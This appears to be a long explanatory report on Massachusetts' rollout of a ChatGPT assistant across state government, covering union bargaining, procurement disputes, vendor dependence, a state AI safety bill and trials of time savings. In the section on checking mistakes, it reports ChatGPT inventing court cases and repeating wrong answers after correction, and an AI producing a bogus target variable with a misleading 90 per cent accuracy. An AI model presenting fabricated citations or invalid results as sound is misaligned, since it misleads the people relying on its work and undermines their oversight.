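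On these precedents, the union has a fairly weak claim to bargain over a truly optional assistant when it is introduced, because an employee who never opens it has the same hours, duties and targets as before. The claim becomes much stronger if managers raise targets because the assistant exists, or begin to judge staff by their prompts. The state has told employees that it won't actively monitor them through the assistant. That promise is in an FAQ, which the state can rewrite on its own, so a union has good reason to want it in a signed agreement.

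So McGoldrick was right that bargaining should come before the rollout wherever the duty to bargain applies, but the duty does not cover every new tool. Most agencies had no access to the assistant on 13 February, so the state still had time to bargain over how it would affect their employees.

### The terms NAGE had already signed

NAGE's contract with the state complicates its case. The current *Collective Bargaining Agreement* between the Commonwealth of Massachusetts and NAGE's Unit 6, which includes information-technology staff, runs from July 2024 to June 2027. It gives the state "complete control and discretion over its organization and technology" except where another clause limits that control. NAGE also agreed that the state need not bargain further while the contract lasts.

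The administration could rely on those clauses, though a similar defence failed in the MassHealth case. The Massachusetts Appeals Court required a "clear and unmistakable" waiver of the right to bargain and found none. But Local 509's contract expressly preserved existing practice on telephones. NAGE's contract has no such protection for prompts, and under it, employees who use state technology consent to inspection of any data. NAGE would probably find it harder than Local 509 did to stop managers from reading what its members type.

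The contract's chapter on technological change does limit the state's freedom. The state must notify the union at least ten working days before any proposed change. A joint committee, with equal numbers from each side, is to review the effects on matters such as pay grades, training and job redesign. Both parties also declare that "technology was not intended to replace state employees", but this statement of intent does not forbid layoffs.

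Ten working days before the launch was 30 January, three days after EOTSS named the apparent successful bidder. If the overview in launch week was NAGE's first notice, it came too late for any Unit 6 employees among the first users. The union's consent to the EOTSS pilot weakens that complaint, and staff elsewhere were due to get access later. The argument is still more concrete than the general one McGoldrick made in public. If it succeeded, the union's gain would be modest, because the committee discusses and recommends, and the state can still go ahead.

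McGoldrick's worry about discipline has some basis in existing rules. The log-in notice in the MassHealth case warned that employees who used state systems contrary to EOTSS policies could face discipline up to termination. The 2009–2012 *Collective Bargaining Agreement* required "just cause" to suspend, demote or discharge a Unit 6 employee with at least six months' service, and the current contract has an article on disciplinary action with the same title. An arbitrator applying that standard would normally ask whether the employee had clear rules and proper training. Because arbitration helps only after the state has imposed a penalty, NAGE could instead bargain for a rule that protects employees who make an honest mistake while following their training.

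### The administration's reply

The administration answered mainly with assurances. It tells employees in the FAQ that the assistant will not change their job descriptions, and Myers, the EOTSS general counsel, repeated at the spring panel that using it was voluntary. The Human Resources Division, the only office that can make commitments to NAGE on working conditions, welcomed the purchase. Its head, Melissa Pullin, called the assistant an "employee-focused resource", according to PSHRA's *Massachusetts Launches Enterprise AI Assistant Across State Government*.

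McGoldrick said the administration agreed to bargain and that the two sides planned to meet the week after the launch. There appears to be no public report of how those talks ended, or of any formal charge by NAGE at the Department of Labor Relations. The two sides may have settled the matter quietly, or the union may have dropped it.

### Local 509's agreement on benefits calls

Local 509 has reached an agreement over a different AI tool. The union represents around 9,000 state employees, including call-centre staff at the Department of Transitional Assistance (DTA), where a program has summarised food-benefit calls since December 2025. Natalia Berthet Garcia, a union spokesperson, told The Shoestring that members were satisfied because the agreement would protect jobs and keep use of the tool voluntary.

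Those terms address two of NAGE's worries, but they cover only this program, not the ChatGPT assistant. The wording is not public, so it is unclear whether "protect jobs" rules out only layoffs or also stops the department from leaving posts empty when people retire. The Shoestring's account mentions no protection for a caseworker who misses an error in a summary.

Berthet Garcia said the tool might be useful, but that a huge number of calls go unanswered every day because the department lacks capacity. She said "what will actually allow DTA to help more clients is hiring more staff". The union has an interest in such hiring because it would gain members. The pilot was too small to test her claim, with about 400 calls by March 2026. If each summary saved three minutes (an assumed figure), the pilot would have saved 20 hours, about half a week's work for one person.

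A full rollout could free much more time, but callers would benefit only if staff spent it answering phones. The department could check this by publishing each office's share of unanswered calls from before and after it gets the tool. It could then compare the cost of any improvement with the cost of hiring more staff.

### Local 668's agreement in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's agreement covers generative AI more broadly. Steve Catanese, president of SEIU Local 668, approached state officials after they announced their ChatGPT pilot in 2024 because he feared for his members' jobs. The talks led to two documents in March 2025: a public letter in which Governor Josh Shapiro set out eight principles for using AI, and a side letter added to the union's contract. The side letter covers nearly 10,000 employees, according to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed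 to AI protections*. It binds the state as an employer, whereas a later governor could drop the principles in the public letter.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the agreement requires human workers to "oversee, review, and guide" what the tools produce. *Bargaining Victory* (Miller and Conti-Cook, 2025) describes this as human involvement at every step, lists safeguards against discrimination among the other terms, and notes that the agreement has no end date. Miller and Conti-Cook advised Catanese, so they are not neutral about the result. Massachusetts has a similar rule on human review, but the state wrote it as a policy and can amend it without asking a union.

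The agreement also defines a public employee as a person and generative AI as a tool. The union could cite that definition if an agency tried to count software as filling a caseworker's post. The definition would help less if the agency left the post vacant and gave the remaining caseworkers AI tools and more cases. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, questioned how well human review works, asking the Inquirer whether the reviewers have enough training to catch subtle errors.

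Asked whether the deal's protections were guaranteed forever, Catanese said no, but he thought almost no other public servants in the country had any. As far as he knew, no other state had negotiated AI protections with a union. Local 509's agreement appears to be a narrow exception.

Local 668 also gained a regular forum where its members and managers from the Department of Human Services discuss how AI could help caseworkers. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says it used their suggestions to improve COMPASS, its online benefits system. This is the state's own account, but it suggests that the group has some influence.

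Pennsylvania also started using ChatGPT before bargaining. It began its pilot in 2024, reached the agreement in 2025, and had more than 3,000 employees using AI tools by August 2026. NAGE seems to have thought it was accepting a similar sequence, with a limited pilot first and bargaining before the expansion.

NAGE will soon have another chance to seek such terms. Either side may request talks on a new Unit 6 contract from 1 January 2027, and the clause that limits further bargaining under the current contract would not stop the union from raising AI in those talks. The current contract also provides for a few pilot projects to make services more efficient, with part of any savings going back to employees in the unit. NAGE could use that provision as a model and ask for a share of any savings from the assistant.

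## The objections to OpenAI and to how it was chosen

State Representative Erika Uyterhoeven, a Somerville Democrat, objected to OpenAI and to how the state chose it. She made her case in her newsletter within days of the launch, under the title *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you*. The advocacy group Progressive Massachusetts campaigned on the same points.

Her central complaint was that the administration had not released the contract, the names of any other bidders or the scores it gave them. Without these, nobody outside government could judge the data protections or tell whether the competition had been real. Healey had committed the state to one company for three years, and agencies that hold residents' health and benefits records would use its software in their daily work.

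Uyterhoeven also questioned the competition. The state bought ChatGPT through Carahsoft, which she called OpenAI's exclusive government reseller, so in her view the process ran through "a channel that was built for OpenAI to win". She wrote that a task force full of executives with financial ties to OpenAI had recommended the deal. OpenAI also worked for federal immigration and defence agencies, at a time when immigrant families feared that enrolling in Medicaid would expose them to deportation.

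She asked Healey for the complete procurement documents, the data processing agreement, conflict-of-interest disclosures from the task force, and a plan to involve workers and the public in decisions about AI. Progressive Mass' appeal *Tell Gov. Healey* urged supporters to ask their legislators whether the Joint Committee on Advanced IT would hold hearings. Within about a week, MASSterList described "mounting pressure from the left", in a passage that the group reproduced in *News Covers PM’s Call for Openness about OpenAI Contract* (2026).

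### Who could bid, and who did

Massachusetts buys much of its software in two stages. First, the state invites vendors to apply to join a statewide contract, which covers a broad category such as cloud services. Vendors describe in general terms what they sell, and the state accepts several of them. Later, an agency posts an RFQ, and only vendors on the relevant contract may answer with a specific product and price. Executive agencies must buy through these contracts whenever possible, according to EOTSS's *IT opportunities for vendors*.

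The state's template for such purchases, *Software and Cloud Solutions*, sets out the steps of the second stage. Vendors submit questions, and the state posts its answers on its bidding website. Vendors then submit offers and may demonstrate their products. Finally, the state posts a notice naming the apparent successful bidder.

EOTSS posted the RFQ for the assistant on 22 September 2025 and gave vendors until 17 October to respond. Any vendor on either of two statewide contracts could bid, according to HigherGov's copy of the bid record, *RFQ 26-04261 for AI Assistant and Implementation Partner*. One contract covers cloud services. The other covers "nearly all software available on the market", and its vendors include resellers, software publishers and consultants, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts user guide.

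Uyterhoeven was therefore wrong to describe the RFQ as issued under a contract that Carahsoft held and controlled. The state's purchasing division manages both contracts, and Carahsoft was one of many vendors on them. A rival AI company could have bid directly if it was on either contract, or through a reseller that was. The RFQ text posted by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts names no vendor and requires features that several companies could supply, such as an option to retain no data.

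Her claim that Carahsoft was OpenAI's exclusive reseller is harder to check. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced that by September 2026 it had an agreement that let state and local governments buy ChatGPT directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. There may have been fewer ways to buy it in January. But even if Carahsoft was the exclusive reseller, other companies' products could still have competed, and only offers of ChatGPT would have had to come through Carahsoft.

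The two-stage system does narrow the field, because a company could not bid, however good its product, unless it or one of its resellers was on one of the two contracts.

It is still unclear who bid. HigherGov's copy of the record lists no bidders, and the only one Young found in the bidding documents was Carahsoft. BINJ reported that the state had planned to announce a result on 31 October. In its final offer, dated 30 October, OpenAI answers detailed questions from the state about licences and usage credits. The state was evidently taking OpenAI seriously by then, almost three months before it named a winner, but it may have sent similar questions to others.

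Government Technology described the procurement as competitive. It was open to competing bids, and the state could show whether it received any by publishing the list of bidders and their scores.

### The task force and its ties to OpenAI

Healey created the AI Strategic Task Force by executive order to make Massachusetts a leader in AI-driven economic growth. In December 2024 the task force recommended a Massachusetts AI Hub, according to EOTSS. The Shoestring described the proposed hub as a way to give universities, companies and government open access to data and computing power. EOTSS's account does not mention a recommendation to buy an assistant or to choose OpenAI. The Shoestring refers to "the advisory board which recommended OpenAI", but only when summarising Uyterhoeven's criticism, and neither she nor the article cites a document for that claim. The task force recommended the hub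 nine months before EOTSS invited bids.

The ties she lists vary in strength. Soundar Srinivasan is a director in Microsoft's AI programme, and Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI. Vipin Mayar is an executive at Fidelity Investments, which had invested in OpenAI's latest funding round. Both employers would gain, however slightly, from OpenAI's growth. Spyros Matsoukas is a vice president at Amazon, which had a $38 billion deal with OpenAI.

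The other two are weaker examples. Sears Merritt's employer, the insurer MassMutual, uses OpenAI-powered tools, and Meghan Verena Joyce's company builds products on OpenAI's technology. A customer does not normally profit when its supplier wins another customer. Even Microsoft's interest was mixed, because it sells Copilot, a rival assistant that Massachusetts had piloted.

Uyterhoeven named five of the 22 advisers, too few to support her description of the task force as "dominated" by executives with financial ties to OpenAI. Her stronger objection was that the task force, by her account, included no employee who would use the assistant and no community organisation.

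The purchase would involve a conflict of interest only if someone with a stake in OpenAI influenced the choice. That could have happened informally, but no evidence of it has emerged. The most important disclosures would come from the people who scored the bids, and the state does not appear to have named them.

### When the contract became available

Uyterhoeven was right that the contract was not public at launch. Young asked officials for a copy on 13 February and got no response that day. Soon afterwards, the Boston public radio station WBUR posted part of the bid online, OpenAI's *AI Assistant & Implementation Partner Response to questions* (2025), which OpenAI had marked confidential.

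In March The Shoestring reported that the contract forbids OpenAI from training its models on state data. In April Blank quoted the contract's wording on connectors and custom agents, so at least one outside writer had the text within two months of the launch. It is not known exactly when that writer obtained it, or whether the state published the contract or supplied it on request.

That answers only part of Uyterhoeven's request. Blank mentions terms on the use and deletion of agency data but does not quote them. The state does not appear to have since released a list of bidders, their scores or an explanation for choosing a single vendor.

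Christopher Smith, a spokesperson for EOTSS, told The Shoestring that the office had followed "a rigorous, transparent procurement process", as the state does for other IT purchases. Blank also thought the state had used a standard procedure. "Transparent" fairly describes how the purchase began, because the state posted its requirements almost five months before the launch and BINJ wrote about them in October. But the choice of OpenAI was not transparent, and outsiders can neither compare it with any alternative nor confirm that the process was rigorous. Smith said the state had centred "privacy, security, equity, and responsible innovation", but he did not say how the evaluators scored OpenAI on any of them.

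### Depending on one supplier

Uyterhoeven warned that once 40,000 people had built their routines around one company's tool, switching would become "practically impossible". Blank said more mildly that the state risks relying too much on one technology company. He recommended a balance between buying commercial products and building tools from open-source code.

How hard it would be to leave ChatGPT depends on what employees build with it. Those who only use the chat window could switch fairly easily. A caseworker who has learned to describe a task clearly and check the answer can do the same with Claude or Gemini, and finished memos are ordinary files. Saved prompts are text that can be copied, though some would need rewriting because models respond differently to the same instructions. Employees might lose their past conversations and what the assistant had remembered about their work.

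Custom agents would take more effort to replace. An agency could copy an agent's instructions into another product, but someone would have to attach the reference files again, decide who may use it and test it on realistic cases. Connectors would probably take the most work, because each would need a new technical link to the new supplier's product and, for sensitive records, another legal and security review.

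Retraining would add to the cost of switching products. If each of the 40,000 employees spent one hour learning a new product, at an assumed $50 an hour, it would cost $2 million, almost half of the reported annual fee. Switching would be expensive but far from impossible. Each connector an agency added would make Uyterhoeven's warning more accurate.

OpenAI's pricing gave the state a strong reason to put everyone on one product. The company offered 20,000 licences for $2.64 million a year and 40,000 for $3.36 million, so the second 20,000 would have added $720,000 a year. A rival supplying the other half of the workforce would have had to charge $3 per user per month to match that.

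The bid also included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced features, after which using them would require credits. OpenAI estimated that a typical policy analyst would need 3,500 to 5,000 credits a year. One message to GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons longer before answering, used 10 credits, so the estimate covers only one or two such messages per working day. Analysts who got used to more during the free period would have to cut back, or the state would have to pay more. Administrators can set limits, and employees who run out of credits can still use the basic model.

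These were partly standard sales terms. Carahsoft's purchase guide lists the same 60-day offer and training by Slalom and Boston Consulting Group.

Low opening prices are a further reason for caution. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the federal government for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Under the September 2026 agreement, governments pay according to use, at half the usual rate, so the bill now grows as employees come to rely on the tool. Massachusetts anticipated this problem and told bidders in the RFQ to explain their pricing beyond the initial term.

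Some governments offer more than one model. According to Uyterhoeven in February 2026, the federal Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff both ChatGPT and Claude, and Georgia had approved several vendors. Employees with two products can compare answers to the same question, and their agency has an alternative if one company raises its prices or has an outage. But the agency must also secure both systems and train staff to use them, and it may lose a volume discount.

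A state could also build its own chat application and connect it to a company's model. Vermont's ChatVT works this way, using OpenAI's technology. In principle, Vermont could change the model without changing the interface employees use.

Massachusetts could reduce its dependence without buying a second product. Agencies could keep copies of their agents' instructions and test questions outside ChatGPT, and EOTSS could rebuild one agent in a rival product to find out how long it takes. The RFQ required that the state be able to export activity records for audit and compliance, but its technical requirements do not mention moving custom agents. A less binding contract would also help, such as the September GSA agreement, which is open to states and has no minimum order or spending commitment.

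### OpenAI's work for immigration and defence agencies

Uyterhoeven said the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI tools, published in January 2026, shows that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses OpenAI's technology across enforcement and operations. She added that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses and had hired its chief security officer from Palantir, a company that built a deportation targeting system for ICE using Medicaid data. CommonWealth Beacon also reported that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon.

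She argued that residents had to trust a company with these ties before they could see what protections the contract contained. She did not accuse the state of handing data to ICE. ICE's use of OpenAI's models does not in itself give the agency access to another customer's workspace. The privacy risk for Massachusetts residents therefore depends more on the contract, the technical safeguards and the state's response to federal demands for data than on OpenAI's other clients.

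The ethical objection holds even if the data is safe. Someone who wants Massachusetts to protect immigrants may not want state money to go to a company that helps deport them. But the state would struggle to apply that principle consistently. Microsoft, whose log-in system the state uses, also sells to the Pentagon, and a ban on every company that does so would exclude much of the software industry.

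Uyterhoeven preferred Anthropic's record, which included keeping restrictions on military uses of Claude. Anthropic had also taken Pentagon work, so choosing it would have weakened the objection but not removed it. A narrower rule might exclude companies whose products help select people for deportation. To apply it, the state would need to know whether ICE uses OpenAI's tools to choose whom to arrest or only for tasks such as drafting memos. Uyterhoeven's newsletter does not describe the individual uses.

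She also questioned OpenAI's commitment to safety. She wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the week of the launch, and that 42 state attorneys general, including Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts, had raised serious concerns about AI safety. The state judged bidders partly on their commitment to responsible AI, so the evaluators may have considered OpenAI's record. The priorities in the RFQ do not mention bidders' work for law enforcement or the military.

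### The Boston.com reader poll

Soon after the announcement, the news site Boston.com asked readers whether they agreed with Healey's decision. Of the 141 who answered, 91 (65 per cent) said no, 42 (30 per cent) said yes and 8 said it depended (Jonas, 2026, *Readers push back on ChatGPT use in Massachusetts executive branch*).

The poll cannot show what Massachusetts residents think, because readers chose whether to respond. Those who dislike AI may be more eager to answer a question about it than those who think the plan is fine. If Boston.com's readers were evenly split but opponents were twice as likely to respond, the result would have been almost exactly the same. More votes would not correct this. Boston.com's readers may also differ from other residents, and the site calls such polls unscientific.

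In the comments, opponents worried about privacy, false answers and the environmental cost of data centres. The state had partly anticipated the last concern, since the RFQ required training to cover AI's environmental impact. Several supporters argued that employees would use AI regardless, so the state should give them an approved tool. One opponent from Cambridge would have accepted a chatbot that answered residents' questions from the state website, which is close to what the Registry's virtual assistant already did.

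### The AI safety bill

In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would regulate the leading AI companies, including OpenAI. Independent evaluators would have to review the most capable models at least every 120 days for catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

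OpenAI opposed the plan. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, warned in August that inconsistent state rules do not make anyone safer. "It just means confusion," he said. The company argued that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared. It preferred Illinois's law, which requires an annual audit of whether companies follow their own safety rules. Fowler compared that audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart.

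The comparison shows how much more demanding the Massachusetts plan is, but an Illinois audit could find that a company had followed all its own rules even though they missed a serious danger. Anthropic supported the bill, which put it at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Massachusetts was now a customer of a company that it might also regulate. Uyterhoeven's concerns about influence suggest that the contract could make the state more lenient. Before the purchase, Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative had made the opposite argument to BINJ, saying that "It's much easier to regulate a technology that the government is using." Officials who use a product every day may understand it better, but they may also be reluctant to upset its supplier.

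There is little sign that the contract changed Healey's position on AI regulation. She left the safety provisions out of her own economic development proposal, but she had already said in the summer of 2025, before the state invited bids, that she was "less focused on regulation of AI" than on investment, Young reported. In September 2026 she called for federal regulation, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). That was a shift towards regulation but did not commit her to the Senate's plan. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the provisions, also thought AI regulation should be a federal priority, but he wanted states to adopt their own safeguards, according to Moberg's *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (2026).

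In early December 2026 the bill's fate was still undecided. The House had passed its version without the AI provisions, and six negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, had been trying to agree on a common text since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). In November, *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that the legislature would finish all 13 bills then stuck in negotiations. Legislators were no more certain on 3 December, according to *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest* (Lisinski, 2026). The bill will expire unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027. If they do, Healey will have to decide whether to sign it.

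## Does an assistant save time once its output is checked?

Pennsylvania ran the closest trial so far of the product that Massachusetts bought. It gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees in 14 agencies and followed them for 12 months, until March 2025. The employees estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day, and 85 per cent called the experience somewhat or very positive, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). If all 40,000 executive-branch employees in Massachusetts saved that much, the total would equal the working time of nearly 8,000 people. More careful studies have found smaller savings, and few counted the time spent finding and fixing the software's mistakes.

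### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes

The estimate of 95 minutes saved a day comes from an exit survey, in which employees also estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day. If both estimates are right, 35 minutes with ChatGPT replaced about 130 minutes of ordinary work. That can happen with the first draft of a long document, but it is hard to believe as a daily average when 48 per cent of participants used the tool only as needed.

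To answer the survey, employees had to guess how long each task would have taken without ChatGPT. People can misjudge even whether AI made them faster or slower. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which software developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 20 per cent slower. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, and programming is unlike office correspondence, but office workers have no better way to tell how long a task would have taken without AI.

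The participants were also unlike the average state employee, as they had volunteered and tended to have postgraduate degrees. Officials hand-picked the first group from among the volunteers. Only 136 of the 175 gave feedback, and the state acknowledges that people who stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. The state did not follow similar employees without ChatGPT, so it could not separate the tool's effect from other influences, such as a quiet month or a new manager.

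The pilot is better evidence of what employees did with the tool. Writing accounted for 36 per cent of the uses they reported, research and learning for 27 per cent, and summarising for 13 per cent. They also mentioned these uses most often when asked where ChatGPT had fallen short. At the start they expected to use it for six tasks on average, but they later reported half as many. Some thought it would save them time but were too busy to learn it. In one project, employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 technology policies, which ran to more than 500 pages, into 34, a reduction that anyone can confirm by counting the policies.

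A smaller pilot in North Carolina had similar results, according to the NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). Participants again estimated their own time savings, which they put at 30 to 60 minutes a day or more, and again 85 per cent were positive.

By August 2026 Pennsylvania had expanded its AI tools to more than 3,000 users, most of them without ChatGPT Enterprise. The state's announcement, *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, repeats the pilot's 95 minutes and gives no new estimate for the larger group. Maddy Dwyer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nihill that other governments should follow Pennsylvania's example instead of buying AI "with no clear goal or measurements in mind". The state deserves credit for publishing its failures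 along with its successes, but it mostly documented employees' opinions of the tool's value.

### Larger trials in Britain and Australia

The UK government ran a much bigger trial in late 2024, using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Twelve organisations gave it to 20,000 employees for three months. The 7,115 who answered a survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). About one in six noticed no clear saving. This trial had no comparison group either.

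Part of the gap between Britain's 26 minutes and Pennsylvania's 95 comes from how the British average was calculated. Respondents picked a time band, and the analysts used the middle of each band and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The average could not have exceeded 60 minutes even if every respondent had chosen the top band.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took part in the same trial, did compare users with non-users. It surveyed 1,716 employees with Copilot and 2,535 without it about eight routine tasks. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day as its main result.

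The 19-minute figure appears to be the average saving per task, so the total saving for a whole day is unclear. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. They average 19 minutes and add up to 155. A daily saving of 155 minutes would be hard to reconcile with users' direct answers, since only 30 per cent of them said they saved more than an hour a day.

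The estimate also depends heavily on how the analysts adjusted for differences between the groups. It was 10 minutes with no adjustment. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar factors barely changed it, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The department says this is because enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without the assistant. That may be right, but employees got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured either group before the trial, so the real effect could lie outside the department's published range.

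Australia's government trial had the same weakness. It distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024, and agencies nominated the staff who received them, according to the Digital Transformation Agency.

### A trial that scored the work

The most useful British evaluation, and one of the smallest, is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, about 30 per cent of them to employees it chose at random. For one week in November 2024, 300 people kept diaries of every task they did with Copilot, recording how long each took and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

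The department then made two corrections that the other trials lacked. It counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the employee had thrown the output away, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. The average saving on drafting documents fell slightly, from 1.5 hours per task to 1.3. Editing documents fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, and brainstorming from 2.1 to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The second correction may be too harsh, because an extra task can be worth doing, but it removes savings on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

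Evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot carry out short tasks. A second analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
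| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

For slides, Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but a colleague would have had to correct their work, so a survey of time saved can mislead. For summaries, Copilot users were both faster and more accurate. Only 11 people took part, so differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the department treats the results as a supplement to the diaries.

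The trial found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, though it collected little data on that question. Employees who received a licence at random were about as satisfied as the volunteers, which weakens the common criticism that enthusiasm drives the positive ratings in such trials. But the random group had 30 per cent of the licences and returned only 18 per cent of the diaries, so its less interested members may have dropped out.

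### A randomised study of office workers

Random assignment solves the selection problem because chance alone determines who gets the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Copilot for six months. The study used activity logs from Microsoft's programs rather than estimates.

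Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without, or about 16 minutes per working day. That average includes people who rarely or never opened Copilot. For workers who used it in more than half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, nearly a third of their email time. Some evidence suggested that these workers also finished documents 5 to 25 per cent faster. Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot most during video meetings. An employer that gives licences to a whole workforce is likely to see an email saving closer to 1.3 hours a week, at least at first.

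Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The logs did not include the content of anyone's work, so the study cannot show whether the emails were accurate or how carefully people checked them. Time spent checking an email against a file in another program might not be included in the email figure. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, found that Copilot users replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster, which suggests they did not leave more messages unanswered.

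Workers with licences used Copilot in 6 per cent of weeks at one firm and 75 per cent at another. A person's firm was a better predictor of their use than their industry or previous work habits. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management practices explain part of the difference between firms. Massachusetts agencies could differ just as widely, so an average for the whole executive branch might combine large savings in some offices with none in others.

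### Why the results differ, and how they apply to Massachusetts

Some of the variation in time saved comes from the type of work. Government software developers in Britain reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, more than twice the figure for general office staff, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. The article includes a warning that optimism may have inflated the estimates.

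Controlled experiments tend to test one task that suits the tool, whereas office workers have to find out where it helps. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that laboratory studies are better at identifying causes and workplace studies are better at showing what happens in practice. A large gain on one task may save little of the working week. If an employee spends two hours a week summarising reports and Copilot cuts that by two-thirds, the saving is 80 minutes, or about 3 per cent of a 40-hour week.

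The British results do not transfer directly to Massachusetts. Transcribing or summarising a meeting was the most common use in the Business and Trade diaries, at 16 per cent of all tasks, with an adjusted saving of 0.7 hours each time, but Massachusetts restricts that use. Copilot also works inside the programs people already have open, while ChatGPT is a separate workspace unless an agency sets up connectors. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to front-line staff in its job centres, so its figures are weak evidence about the people who serve the public at the RMV or MassHealth.

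The trials also predate current models. They ran between 2023 and early 2025, when ChatGPT and Copilot relied on models of the GPT-4 generation. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 are better at spreadsheets, searching for sources and tasks with many steps, so the poor scores for slides and data analysis are probably out of date. Pennsylvania noted that updates fixed some of its employees' problems, but came too late for much of the pilot. Savings today could well be larger than in these trials, but no known government trial has scored the work of a 2026 model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

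### How well people catch mistakes

Under its "human at the helm" rule, Massachusetts relies on employees to check what the assistant produces. Such checks caught errors in Pennsylvania's pilot. When one employee asked legal questions, ChatGPT repeatedly cited court cases as directly on point, but the employee looked them up and found that they did not exist or did not contain the law described. When the employee pointed out the error, ChatGPT responded with an apology and more wrong answers. The employee said its answers on legal matters were "almost never correct". Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had invented the number of years' experience that some legal jobs required.

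An invented case is fairly easy to catch, because a search for it turns up nothing. Subtle errors are harder, and Chinmayi Sharma asked whether reviewers can spot them. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) gives examples. Experts who examined AI-drafted documents about drug studies found no critical regulatory errors, but they did find an onset time of 11 hours confused with one of 7, an increase confused with a decrease, and harmful effects that the original studies had not reported. Each of those sentences would read well to someone without the study at hand. In a benefits office, the equivalent might be a letter that gives an applicant 30 days to reply instead of 10.

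Ma and colleagues tested something close to Sharma's question with a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked 20 professionals, including designers, product managers and data scientists, to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without intervention, the AI would make up a stand-in for this missing record from other facts about each employee, then use those same facts to predict it. This produced a meaningless accuracy score of about 90 per cent or higher.

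Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a working model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. People who delegated more to the AI finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in something invalid. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the AI's assumptions, and they completed less in the 30 minutes allowed. The study is small, and the researchers designed the task to provoke this mistake, so it does not give an error rate for ordinary office work, but it does show that careful checking can use up the time the tool saves.

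The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger randomised study in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-labelled suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Researchers call this overreliance on automated output "automation bias". It is a particular concern for a voluntary tool, because its heaviest users are likely to be the employees who trust it most.

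People can miss errors even when they know there may be some. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed some mistakes in chatbot answers even though they knew what the experiment was about. Using AI to check may not help either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested people looking for flaws in requirements, the documents that set out what software must do. ChatGPT did not significantly change how long the inspection took, and the study reports a negative effect on the inspection overall.

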